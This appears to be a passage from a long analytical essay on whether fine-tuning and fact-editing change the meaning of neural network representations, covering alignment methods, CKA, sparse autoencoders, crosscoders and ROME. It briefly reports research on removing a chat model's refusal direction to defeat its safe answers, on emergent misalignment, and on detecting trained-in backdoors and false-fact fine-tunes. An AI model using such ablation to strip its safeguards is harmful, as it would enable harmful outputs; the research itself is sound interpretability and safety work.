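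The cosines are the same whether or not the engineer rotates the readers to match. If the readers are rotated, "dog" keeps its meaning on every view. If they aren't, the later layers will treat dogs as birds, because the vector for "dog" now lies exactly where the vector for "bird" used to be. A localist who looks only at causes would say that the vector still means "dog". A holist who counts its effects would say that its meaning has changed, and so might a theorist who thinks that readers determine content.

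When only "bird" moves, the old probe still detects dogs, since the first coordinate is 1 for dogs and at most 0.8 for anything else. A localist says that "dog" has kept its meaning, while a strict holist says that its meaning has changed because its relation to "bird" has changed. A molecularist needs to know whether "bird" is among the few representations on which "dog" depends. A holist who appeals to similarity can say that "dog" has changed only somewhat, because one of its two cosines is the same, but must still decide how much change to allow.

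### A novel, a short story and an encyclopedia

Grindrod and colleagues tested how unstable holistic meanings are in practice. They began with Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words but only about 5,300 different ones. They built a vector for each different word by counting the words that appeared within ten places of it, then compared the vectors by cosine similarity. The nearest neighbours of "know" included "understand", "see", "think" and "feel".

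They then added Ernest Hemingway's story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", which is set in a café and has just under 1,500 words, and built the vectors again. The cosine of "know" and "understand" rose from 0.95231 to 0.95284, and the other values in the list changed by similarly tiny amounts. The nearest neighbours of "know" stayed in the same order, but those of "glass" changed from "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" in the novel alone to "saucer", "waiter" and "table" with the story added.

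The word counts explain the difference. Stein uses "know" 1,405 times and Hemingway only three, but he adds five uses of "glass" to her two. Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge that part of the change in "glass" also comes from ambiguity, because the model has one vector for both the material and the drinking vessel.

In a larger test, they trained word2vec on 372,194 Wikipedia articles, about 143 million words, and then on the same articles plus the whole of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, another 21 million. The ten nearest neighbours of "can" stayed the same, except that the last two swapped places. "Atomism" occurs nine times in the Wikipedia sample and 662 times in the encyclopedia, and three of its ten nearest neighbours changed, with "common-sense", "stoics" and "metaphysics" replacing "structuralist", "hegelian" and "dialectics".

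It is hard to say how much of this change the encyclopedia caused, because word2vec's vectors vary between training runs and the neighbours may vary with them. Grindrod and colleagues mention this but do not report how much the neighbours of "atomism" vary when the text stays the same. The neighbours of a word that occurs only nine times are likely to vary a lot. The count tables involve no randomness, so they do not have this problem.

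Grindrod and colleagues conclude that meanings in such models are stable enough for communication. They suggest that a word's meaning is stable roughly in proportion to how often and how consistently people use the word, and they cite earlier work in which vectors from larger collections of text were more stable. If so, new text can change the meaning of "glass" without changing the meaning of "know".

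But this conclusion depends on how Grindrod and colleagues judge sameness of meaning. Every cosine similarity involving "know" changed, so on a strict holist view its meaning changed too. They treat its meaning as nearly the same because its neighbours are the same, so in their model meanings need not be holistic even though what determines them is.

Lists of neighbours can also give odd results. When "bird" moves in the animal example, the nearest neighbour of "cat" changes from "dog" to "bird", but the neighbours of "bird" stay in the same order, "cat" then "dog". By this standard "cat" has changed its meaning and "bird" has not, although "bird" is the only vector that moved. This is less likely with thousands of words, where a vector that moves far will usually end up with different neighbours.

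The experiments are also only a rough guide to fine-tuning. Grindrod and colleagues trained each model from scratch on all the text, so Stein's 1,405 uses of "know" were still in the training data after they added Hemingway's three. Fine-tuning continues from trained weights, usually on the new text alone, so the old text may no longer keep the vectors close to their old values. Their models also give a word the same vector in every sentence, whereas a transformer's vector for a word depends on the surrounding sentence.

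### Alignment, and what it hides

Researchers who want to know which vectors have moved can first rotate one space onto the other. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the vectors for the same inputs in two models, a method called orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation or mirror image $R$ that brings them closest together:

$$\min_R \lVert XR - Y \rVert^2 \quad \text{where } R^\top R = I$$

Any movement that remains after the alignment counts as real. William Hamilton and colleagues used this method in 2016 to compare word vectors from different historical periods. They checked that it detected changes linguists already knew about, such as "awful" shifting from "awe-inspiring" to "terrible".

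The method removes every rotation before measuring movement, so it cannot detect when the vectors rotate but the parts of the network that read them don't change to match. It can also assign movement to the wrong vectors. When only "bird" moves in the animal example, the best alignment turns the original space by about 12 degrees, as a compromise between the three animals. "Dog" and "cat" then seem to have moved by 0.21 each and "bird" by 0.43, although "bird" actually moved by 0.63 and the others did not move. If only one of thousands of vectors moved, the others would keep the alignment almost fixed. But if fine-tuning moves a large group of vectors together, the method may attribute part of their movement to the rest.

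### Comparing the relations directly

Relational measures do without alignment. Laakso and Cottrell's correlation is one of them, and neuroscientists use a close relative, representational similarity analysis. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, introduced it because nobody knew which unit of a computer model corresponded to which brain cell or patch of a brain scan. Machine learning researchers often use centred kernel alignment. They subtract the average vector from each model's activations and make a table $K$ for one model and a table $L$ for the other, in which entry $ij$ is the product of the vectors for inputs $i$ and $j$. The score compares the two tables:

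$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the tables are the same except for scale. The rotated animals score exactly 1, and moving "bird" lowers the score to 0.89.

Moving one input changes the score visibly when there are only three, but with ten thousand, a complete change in one concept could leave the score very close to 1. The score also gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. Suppose a layer has one direction for the topic of a text, with a variance of 10, and an independent one for whether the text is a joke, with a variance of 1. If fine-tuning erased the second direction and left the first unchanged, the score would still be about 0.995, although the layer would no longer encode whether a text is a joke.

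Some changes don't affect the score. If "cat" lay halfway between "dog" and "bird", swapping the vectors for "dog" and "bird" would preserve every relation among the three. Laakso and Cottrell's measure would not detect the swap either, because mirror images have the same distances. A probe fitted before the swap would detect it, and so would the readers.

Distances may also match when two networks represent different properties. If every dog in a set of photographs is on grass and every cat is on a sofa, one network could sort the photographs by animal and another by background, and their distances might be much the same. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistakes of this general kind, in which researchers infer similar mechanisms from similar representations, could explain why comparisons between primate vision and neural networks have given contradictory results. Matching distances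 are therefore good evidence of shared content only if the properties that each network might be tracking vary separately across the inputs.

Shea suggests that a comparison of representations should take account of how the next layer responds to the distance between them. Suppose a unit in that layer fires when a signal exceeds 0.5. Raising the signal from 0.45 to 0.55 makes the unit fire, whereas raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 doesn't affect whether it fires. An ordinary distance measure gives more weight to the second change because it is larger. Shea's proposal would give more weight to the first, so the comparison would depend partly on how the representations are used. This fits the view of Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) that calling brain activity a representation implies that later neurons use its information in a way that contributes to behaviour. They recommend testing this by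 changing the activity and observing the effects.

The same kind of test could help to decide whether two meanings are similar enough. Grindrod and colleagues imagine a guest who says yes to peas and is served marrowfat peas, which the guest dislikes. The host and guest had always meant slightly different things by "peas", but the difference didn't matter until the meal. In a network, one could copy the new vector for "dog" into the old model and see whether the parts that read it still produce correct answers about dogs. That would show whether the vector still works for those parts on those questions. A strict holist would object that a vector that works equally well may still have a slightly different meaning.

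### Whether separately trained networks agree

If networks that start from different random weights develop the same relations among their representations, those relations probably reflect the task or the world more than accidents of training. The best support for this comes from colour. Townsend trained a wide range of small networks on several colour tasks and found that their internal arrangements of colours were consistent across networks and matched human judgements of how colours are related.

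With faces, by contrast, Townsend's networks could identify them accurately while differing in which ones they represented as similar, and some of their arrangements did not fit people's ideas of facial similarity. Colours have an order in the light itself, so a network that learns to name them may learn the order as well. Telling Alice from Bob does not require a network to place either of them nearer to Carol. If representations must have the same relations to mean the same, two networks that both recognise Alice perfectly may not share a representation of her. A localist would find that absurd, but a holist could answer that the networks refer to the same woman and represent her differently, which is again the two-factor view.

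Shea reports Francisco Calvo Garzón's objection that networks trained on different samples, or on the same samples in a different order, would almost certainly arrange their points differently. A different order would almost certainly keep the arrangements from being identical, but they can still be similar. In their second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell shuffled the samples in every round of training, and the correlations between networks were still about 0.93. However, these networks had at most ten hidden neurons and five categories, and a language model has to represent far more, including many things that resemble faces more than colours.

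Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starts can learn different dictionaries. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference cannot show that any of its meanings changed. The training objective helps to explain how such differences arise. Suppose a text activates two perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with strength 1. An autoencoder can describe the result, (1, 1), with two latents of strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. If it has room for an extra latent along (0.71, 0.71), that latent can describe the result alone with a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. Training therefore favours including common combinations in a large dictionary, but there isn't room for all of them, and the random start may affect which ones are included.

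Two autoencoders could reconstruct every activation equally well while sharing few latents. If one were trained before fine-tuning and the other afterwards, many latents might therefore seem to have disappeared even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. To estimate how many would disappear anyway, one could train two autoencoders on the original model from different random initialisations and count the latents they don't share.

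## Whether fine-tuning changes what existing representations mean or only how they are used

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse requests it used to answer, or solve problems it used to get wrong. The model's representations may keep their meanings while later layers use them differently, or some of the representations may change meaning. Studies of tuned models have found evidence for both, partly because they measured different things.

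### A wrapper over an old ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on artificial tasks, so they knew which abilities each model had before fine-tuning. In the main experiment, a model learned to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples asked for the number of a's and 0.1% for the number of b's. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to count b's, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could therefore get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

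The tuned model did well on new strings that followed this pattern and badly on strings that did not, which suggests it had learned the shortcut. Jain and colleagues call the extra step a wrapper. If $f$ is the original ability, the tuned model computes $g(f(x))$, and here the wrapper $g$ adds one.

To check whether the original ability was intact, they deleted the neurons whose removal most helped the model to count a's again. When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate (a hundredth of the original one), deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored this ability and made the model worse at counting b's. They also trained linear probes on the tuned model, and could usually still recover the number of a's from it. The probes were less accurate mainly when fine-tuning had used a tenth of the original learning rate and the model had hardly ever been trained to count b's before.

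A third test was to retrain the tuned models on their original task. Models with more practice at counting b's relearned to count a's within 100 to 1,000 steps. The model with almost no practice, which had learned the shortcut, took about 3,000. A comparison model that had originally learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The original ability clearly helped, but this is weaker evidence than the pruning result that fine-tuning left the ability intact.

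In a test closer to ordinary language, Jain and colleagues trained models to write simple children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. The most effective method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a model trained only on stories without twists. They then trained both kinds of model to write twists. After 30 steps, the share was 44% or 56% in the fine-tuned models, depending on the learning rate, and 31% in the model first trained without twists. Probes could still detect twists inside the fine-tuned models, though less well after fine-tuning at the higher rate.

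These results show that fine-tuning can hide an ability without removing it. It is less clear that they show representations keep their meanings. In the counting model, the state that records the number of a's still responds to a's, so a localist would say it still stands for their number. But on Shea's theory it might now represent the number of b's, because its correlation with that number explains the tuned model's success.

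Suppose the tuned model then receives a string with four a's and nine b's, and answers five. The localist would say that the state correctly represents the number of a's and that later neurons misuse it. On the other reading, the state misrepresents the number of b's. A probe for the number of a's would succeed on either reading.

The word "wrapper" can also make preservation look easier to establish than it is. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, show that one can write any fine-tuned transformer as the original model plus something else. If $f^{\text{PT}}_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ of the original model adds to the residual stream and $f^{\text{FT}}_\ell$ is what the tuned layer adds, then

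$$f^{\text{FT}}_\ell(x) = \underbrace{f^{\text{PT}}_\ell(x)}_{\text{pre-training component}} + \underbrace{f^{\text{FT}}_\ell(x) - f^{\text{PT}}_\ell(x)}_{\text{fine-tuning component}}$$

This is always true, because the first component cancels out. If a layer used to compute $3x$ and now computes $-3x$, its original component is still $3x$ and its fine-tuning component is $-6x$, but the layer no longer does what it used to do. The split alone is therefore no evidence that anything survived fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues' pruning test is better evidence because it could have failed. The split is still useful for other purposes. For example, when Nuti and colleagues made the fine-tuning component of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model 25% larger, the model's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24%.

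*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examined whether models fine-tuned for practical purposes, including mathematics, kept an existing mechanism. It studied entity tracking, the ability to follow facts about things in a text, such as which box contains the apple. The original and tuned models mostly used the same circuit, which tracked the position of the correct item. When the researchers ran the original model's circuit inside the tuned models, it performed better than the whole original model, mainly because the tuned models handled information about position better. This is good evidence that one mechanism kept its function, but only for an ability that fine-tuning strengthened. A representation that becomes less useful may be more likely to change.

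### Which layers change

A forward-looking localist needs to know where fine-tuning changes the network, because changes to later layers cannot affect what activates a direction in an earlier one. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) measured this in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In all but one of the standard runs, representations changed most in the layers near the output.

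The concentration near the output might only mean that training changes the weights of the later layers more. Billa therefore repeated the measurements while forcing the weights of every layer to change by the same proportion at each step. In models with up to 350 million parameters, the concentration persisted or disappeared depending on the architecture and the training objective. At about 1.3 billion parameters, the difference between architectures was smaller.

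The usual concentration of changes near the output favours the localist view, but it seems to depend partly on how people train models, not only on how models store information. Some concentration is also expected because each layer receives the accumulated changes of all the layers before it. The pattern supports localism less if a representation's meaning depends partly on how later layers use it, since those are the layers that change most.

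### Using old tools on a tuned model

Another approach is to fit an interpretability tool to the original model and apply it, unchanged, to the tuned one. Jain and colleagues trained the probes in the counting experiment after fine-tuning, so the probes show that the information was present but not whether it had moved.

Sparse autoencoders provide a broader test because each latent's encoder reads the activations along a particular direction, much as a probe does. Applying an old autoencoder therefore amounts to applying thousands of old probes at once. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on six base models (models not yet fine-tuned for chat), which had between 2 and 9 billion parameters and came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each autoencoder had 65,536 latents, of which 100 could be active at a time. The researchers then used these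 autoencoders to reconstruct the activations of the models' chat versions.

The share of variance the autoencoders left unexplained rose by about 5% when the base models processed conversations instead of ordinary web text, and by only another 2 to 3% when the chat models processed the same conversations. Most of the loss therefore came from the change of text, not from fine-tuning. Autoencoders trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the original ones. The Qwen models showed hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in their original training data.

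Earlier researchers had explained such results by the similarity between the two models' activations. Galichin and colleagues tested this on the tokens where the activations differed most (cosine similarity below 0.9), which made up 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. Even on these tokens, the old autoencoder's reconstructions were closer to the chat model's activations than the base model's activations were. Their average squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations.

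The same dictionary could describe both models, but they often activated different latents for the same token. Galichin and colleagues divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in at least one, and got values between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model had 100 active latents, the two would share between about 18 and 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues call this difference feature drift, and conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts instead of creating new ones.

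Their main example is refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, they selected the 64 latents that were most active on harmful requests compared with harmless ones, once for the base model and once for the chat model. Only five latents were in both groups. They then combined the directions from each group to approximate the chat model's "refusal direction", the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing the combination based on the chat model's group from the chat model's activations reduced the proportion of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing the one based on the base model's group reduced it only to about 70%. Adding the chat-based combination to the activations for harmless requests produced refusals about half the time, compared with less than 5% of the time for the base-based combination.

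The two groups may differ partly because the prompts were formatted differently. Galichin and colleagues took the chat model's activations from the last token of its chat template. Base models have no such template, so the researchers took the base model's activations from a line break in a simpler prompt format.

Even if fine-tuning caused the whole difference, it would not follow that these latents kept their meanings. Galichin and colleagues found only that the old directions are still useful for describing the new activations. If a direction hardly ever responded to harmful requests before fine-tuning and responds strongly to them now, a forward-looking localist has reason to say that its meaning has changed. The localist could avoid this conclusion by finding a broader content that fits both models. For example, a latent might stand for wrongdoing if the base model activates it on passages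 that condemn a crime and the chat model also activates it on requests for help with one. Deciding whether the meaning changed would require knowing what else activates the latent in each model.

Steering experiments give some further support for preservation. Galichin and colleagues describe 2025 work in which a direction in base models induced backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Fine-tuning on reasoning strengthened this behaviour. Other studies that year found that directions for personality traits, and for the broad misbehaviour known as emergent misalignment, existed in models before fine-tuning brought those traits out. If a direction produces the same behaviour before and after fine-tuning, its content is the same on any theory that bases content on effects. A localist who bases content on causes would still want to know whether the same inputs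 activate it.

### Crosscoders

An autoencoder trained on the base model can describe the chat model only in terms of the directions it learned there, so it could miss new ones. In 2024, Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, to deal with this problem. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

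First, researchers run the same text $x$ through both models and record the activations at the same layer. An encoder turns the two activation vectors into a single list of latent strengths, $f_j(x)$. Each latent has two directions, one for each model, and the crosscoder uses them to reconstruct both vectors:

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

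Training minimises the reconstruction errors for both models plus a penalty, which in the original version is

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert\right)$$

If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink to nothing. Researchers measure this by comparing the lengths, or norms, of the two directions:

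$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert)}\right)$$

A latent whose chat and base directions both have length 2 has a value of 0.5, and one with a chat direction of length 2 and a base direction of length 0.1 has a value of 0.975. Minder and colleagues count a latent as shared if its value is between 0.4 and 0.6, as specific to the chat model if it is above 0.9, and as specific to the base model if it is below 0.1.

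They noticed that the penalty can make a shared latent look new. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concept contributes a vector of length $c$ to a model's activations whenever its latent has strength 1. The crosscoder chooses the length $a$ of its own direction to minimise

$$(c - a)^2 + \lambda a$$

The best choice is $a = c - \lambda/2$, or zero if that would be negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a contribution of 1 in the chat model gives a direction of length 0.8, but a contribution of 0.15 in the base model gives a direction of length zero. $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is then 1, so the concept wrongly appears to be absent from the base model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

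They call a second fault latent decoupling. If a concept is equally strong in both models, the crosscoder could represent it with one latent that has a direction of length 1 for each model, for a penalty of $\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$. It could also use two latents that are active on the same texts, one with a direction only for the base model and the other with a direction only for the chat model. The penalty is again $2\lambda$, so training does not favour the shared latent. With two latents, it would look as if one concept had disappeared and another had appeared, even though nothing had changed.

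To detect these faults, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of each supposedly new latent's chat direction best fits the activations of each model. If the amount for the base model is close to zero, the latent is specific to the chat model. If the two amounts are about equal, the concept was already in the base model. In the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, they found that most of the 3,176 latents that the original kind of crosscoder classified as specific to the chat model were not.

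They also trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their lengths. This removes the pressure to shrink weak directions and discourages using two latents for one concept, because they would take up two of the limited places. Nearly all the chat-specific latents it found passed the test. Some responded to false statements by the user, others to questions about the model's own feelings or to particular kinds of harmful request. About 40% were active mainly on the special tokens that mark where a user's message or the model's reply begins.

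These latents affect the chat model's predictions. Minder and colleagues added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions differed from the chat model's own. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$, adding the top half reduced the difference by 50% over the first nine tokens of a reply, while adding the bottom half reduced it by only 6%. But over full replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it captured.

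Crosscoders have the opposite fault when fine-tuning is narrow. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, point out that a rare, small change contributes little to the reconstruction error, so an ordinary crosscoder can ignore it. They reserved 80% of the latents for differences between the models and added a term that penalises errors in predicting the difference $\Delta$ between the two models' activations:

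$$\left\lVert \Delta - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \right\rVert^2$$

The columns of $W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ are the directions for the tuned and original models, and $z_\Delta$ contains the strengths of the reserved latents. Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as asserting a false fact or hinting at a secret word. In each model they found latents that strengthened or weakened the trained behaviour when used for steering, and the effects of fine-tuning were usually concentrated in one or two of them. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, likewise found that an autoencoder trained only on activation differences isolated a small trained-in change that an ordinary crosscoder missed.

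So the corrected methods wrongly identify fewer concepts as new after chat training and find more real changes after narrow training. But Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new latent from an old one that has become active on different inputs, because each latent has a single strength for each text, shared by both models. For example, a direction might respond to passages about poison in the base model and to dangerous requests of every kind in the chat model. For texts where only the chat model activates the direction, the crosscoder needs a latent with a chat direction and no base direction. The concept would therefore appear specific to the chat model, although the direction is old. Galichin and colleagues claim to have found this kind of change, so their results do not contradict those of Minder and colleagues.

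### The case for change

The strongest claim that fine-tuning alters existing representations comes from Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*. Chopra started with a version of Gemma 3 1B that Google had already trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned a separate copy on each of four tasks:

- judging whether one sentence follows from another
- solving school mathematics problems
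- refusing harmful requests
- calling software tools in a fixed format

The first three copies were trained on 2,000 examples each, and the last was trained on only 50. Chopra compared each copy with the starting model on the same held-out texts, using autoencoders that Google had trained on the starting model. Chopra kept these autoencoders fixed, so differences between autoencoders cannot explain the results.

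The table gives the average cosine between the starting model and each copy at the end of training. The first figure in each cell is for the raw activations, and the second is for the roughly 262,000 latents of the largest autoencoder.

| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
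| Refusal | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

In every case the activations barely changed direction, while the latents changed much more. Chopra concludes that what the model represents changed, even though the activations looked stable.

To find which concepts fine-tuning had disturbed, Chopra first identified the main directions in which activations had moved. Chopra then shifted the starting model's activations by a typical amount along each direction and recorded which latents switched on or off. A language model sorted the descriptions of the most affected latents into seven categories. At layer 22, 40% of these latents for the sentence task and 25% for the mathematics task concerned computer code, which neither task involves. At layer 7, half of those for the mathematics task concerned unrelated trivia.

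These percentages come from only the ten most affected latents for each direction that stood out, so 40% for the sentence task means four latents. There is also no comparison with random directions, which might disturb just as many latents for code. Because Chopra disturbed the starting model's activations artificially, the results do not show that the same latents switched on or off in the tuned models.

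Chopra also claims that training a model to refuse affects early layers more than late ones, because layer 7 had 30 affected latents and layer 22 had 10. But these totals only mean that three directions stood out at layer 7 and one at layer 22. According to the table, refusal training changed layer 22 more than layer 7, as did training on the other tasks.

The paper is a preprint by one author about one small model, and its figures are not entirely consistent. The latent cosine for the sentence task at layer 22 is 0.509 in the introduction but 0.557 in the results. Both are far below 0.96, so the discrepancy does not affect the main finding. The more important question is whether a fall in the latents' cosine means that any representation's meaning has changed.

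### How a latent can switch off

The autoencoders Chopra used give each latent a threshold. If the reading along the latent's direction is above the threshold, the latent takes the value of that reading. Otherwise, the latent is zero. A small change in the reading can therefore switch a latent off completely.

Suppose an activation vector has length 10 and fine-tuning turns it until its cosine with the old vector is 0.996, the value for two of the tasks at layer 7. The tip of the vector then moves sideways by

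$$10\sqrt{1 - 0.996^2} \approx 0.89$$

Now suppose that a latent has a threshold of 1 and a reading of 1.05 before fine-tuning. If the vector moves directly away from the latent's direction, the reading falls to about

$$0.996 \times 1.05 - 0.89 \approx 0.16$$

and the latent switches off. Yet the direction might still respond to the same kind of text, only with lower readings, and the layers that read it might respond in the same way. Even a fall from 1.05 to 0.99 would have switched it off.

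That is the worst case. The model has 1,152 dimensions, and if the vector had moved sideways in a random direction, a typical latent's reading would have changed by only about $0.89/\sqrt{1152}$, or 0.03. Few latents would be that close to their thresholds. But Chopra found that at layer 7, a single direction accounted for between 68 and 89% of the variation in the movement, depending on the task. Latents that point along such a direction could change a great deal, while most others would hardly change.

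Thresholds might still not explain the whole fall to 0.557. If 100 latents of equal strength were active before and after fine-tuning, a cosine of 0.557 would mean that about 44 of them had been replaced. But latents close to their thresholds may be much weaker than the rest. If ten latents had a strength of 10 and ninety had a strength of 1, replacing all ninety weak ones would reduce the cosine only to 0.92. So thresholds could explain the whole fall only if latents near them made up a large part of the total squared strength, and Chopra's averages do not show whether they did.

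A high cosine between raw activations is also weaker evidence for preservation than it seems, because activations often have a large component that is much the same for every text. For example, if a vector of length 10 has a constant part of length 9.5, the part that varies between texts has a length of about 3.1. Two unrelated texts would then have a cosine of 0.90, and a cosine of 0.96 between the old and new vectors for the same text would mean a cosine of only 0.59 between the parts that vary. The autoencoder subtracts a fixed vector before it reads the activations, which may remove much of the constant part. With these invented numbers, a large change in what distinguishes one text from another would produce roughly the pair of figures that Chopra found at layer 22.

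### Tests that could separate the two readings

The simplest missing control is to disturb the starting model's activations by the same amount without training. A researcher could rotate them by the same angle in random directions, or round the model's weights until the activations had moved as far as they did in fine-tuning. If the latents' cosine also fell to about 0.56, the fall would be stronger evidence about the autoencoder than about fine-tuning.

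A better test would use each latent's readings before the threshold applies. Suppose a latent with a threshold of 1 gave readings between 1.05 and 3 for texts about cats and about 0.2 for texts about dogs. If every reading dropped by 0.9 after fine-tuning, the latent would be inactive for some of the texts about cats. But a threshold of 0.1 would still separate cats from dogs, so a localist should say that the meaning is the same. If the latent instead gave 1.4 for dogs and 0.3 for cats after fine-tuning, no new threshold would restore the old pattern, and the localist should say that the meaning had changed. As with the photographs of cats on sofas, the texts would have to vary animals and backgrounds separately.

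Someone who thinks that readers help to determine content would also need the researcher to increase the activation along the latent's direction by the same amount in both models and compare the effects. If the increase made both models more likely to talk about cats, the readers would still be using the latent in the same way.

The refusal latents that Galichin and colleagues found would be good candidates for both tests, because they affect the chat model's behaviour and most were not among the latents that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the base model. A researcher could collect the texts that activated each latent in the base model and run them through the chat model. If a latent no longer responded to those texts, a forward-looking localist would clearly conclude that its meaning had changed. If it responded to both those texts and harmful requests, localists would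 disagree about whether its meaning had changed, as they did about the cat neuron that began to fire on foxes in daylight.

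## What happens to related knowledge when a single fact is edited

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's answers on many subjects. Editing methods aim to change one fact and leave the rest alone, which makes them the closest thing in a network to a person changing one belief. A strict holist would say that even changing one belief changes every meaning. Suppose a developer edits a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Some other answers should change too, such as which country the tower is in, but others should stay the same, such as which city the Louvre is in. If those change, the edit has done damage.

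### How a rank-one edit works

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the best-known method for editing a single fact, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls a fact. They added noise to the tokens that name the subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. They then restored parts of the network's original activity. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs at that token.

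Meng and colleagues therefore treat the second weight matrix of a middle MLP, $W$, as a lookup table. Its input at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" is a key vector, $k_*$, and its output is a value vector that carries facts about the tower. An edit takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random pieces of text, and average the inputs to $W$ at the name's last token. This gives the key.
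2. Search for a new value vector, $v_*$, that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". A penalty discourages changes to how it completes "The Eiffel Tower is a".
3. Change $W$ so that it maps $k_*$ to $v_*$ while disturbing its outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

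Here $C$ summarises which directions the keys for ordinary text use. The added matrix has rank one, which means that it can push outputs along only one line, in this case from the old value towards the new one. The Eiffel Tower's key receives the whole push. Any other key $k$ receives a share of

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

Without $C$, the edit would also shift the layer's output for the Tokyo Tower partly towards Rome if its key overlapped with the Eiffel Tower's. $C$ can cancel that overlap, much as a suitable probe vector could read "cat" without interference from "happy". But a layer may handle far more keys than it has dimensions, so some interference is likely to remain.

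Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false facts like this one. After the edit, GPT-2 XL ranked the new answer above the old one almost every time for the original question, and for 96.4% of rephrased questions. For neighbouring subjects whose correct answer was still the old one, as "Paris" is for the Louvre, the model ranked the correct answer higher in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reduced this figure to 40.4%. However, ROME's edits work in only one direction. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome won't necessarily mention the tower when asked about Rome's landmarks.

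The edited weights come after the key, so the same texts still produce the same key. A forward-looking localist can therefore say that the key still stands for the Eiffel Tower and that the network now produces false statements about it. A strict holist says the key's content has changed because its effects have changed.

A successful edit is also weaker evidence than it seems of where a model stores a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that success does not show that the edit had to be made in that place, or that it worked better there than it would have elsewhere. An edit can work by changing information as it passes through part of the model, whether or not the fact is stored there.

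### Ripple effects

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call the changes that an edit requires in other facts its ripple effects. They made 4,000 edits from an online database of facts and wrote about 20 to 25 test questions for each, all within two steps of the edited fact. They counted only successful edits, and only questions for which the model knew the relevant facts before the edit. The table gives average accuracy on GPT-2 XL for ROME and for MEMIT, a successor that can edit many facts at once. The examples apply the tests to the Eiffel Tower.

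| What the question tests | Example | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| a logical consequence of the edit | the tower's country is now Italy | 26.5% | 29.0% |
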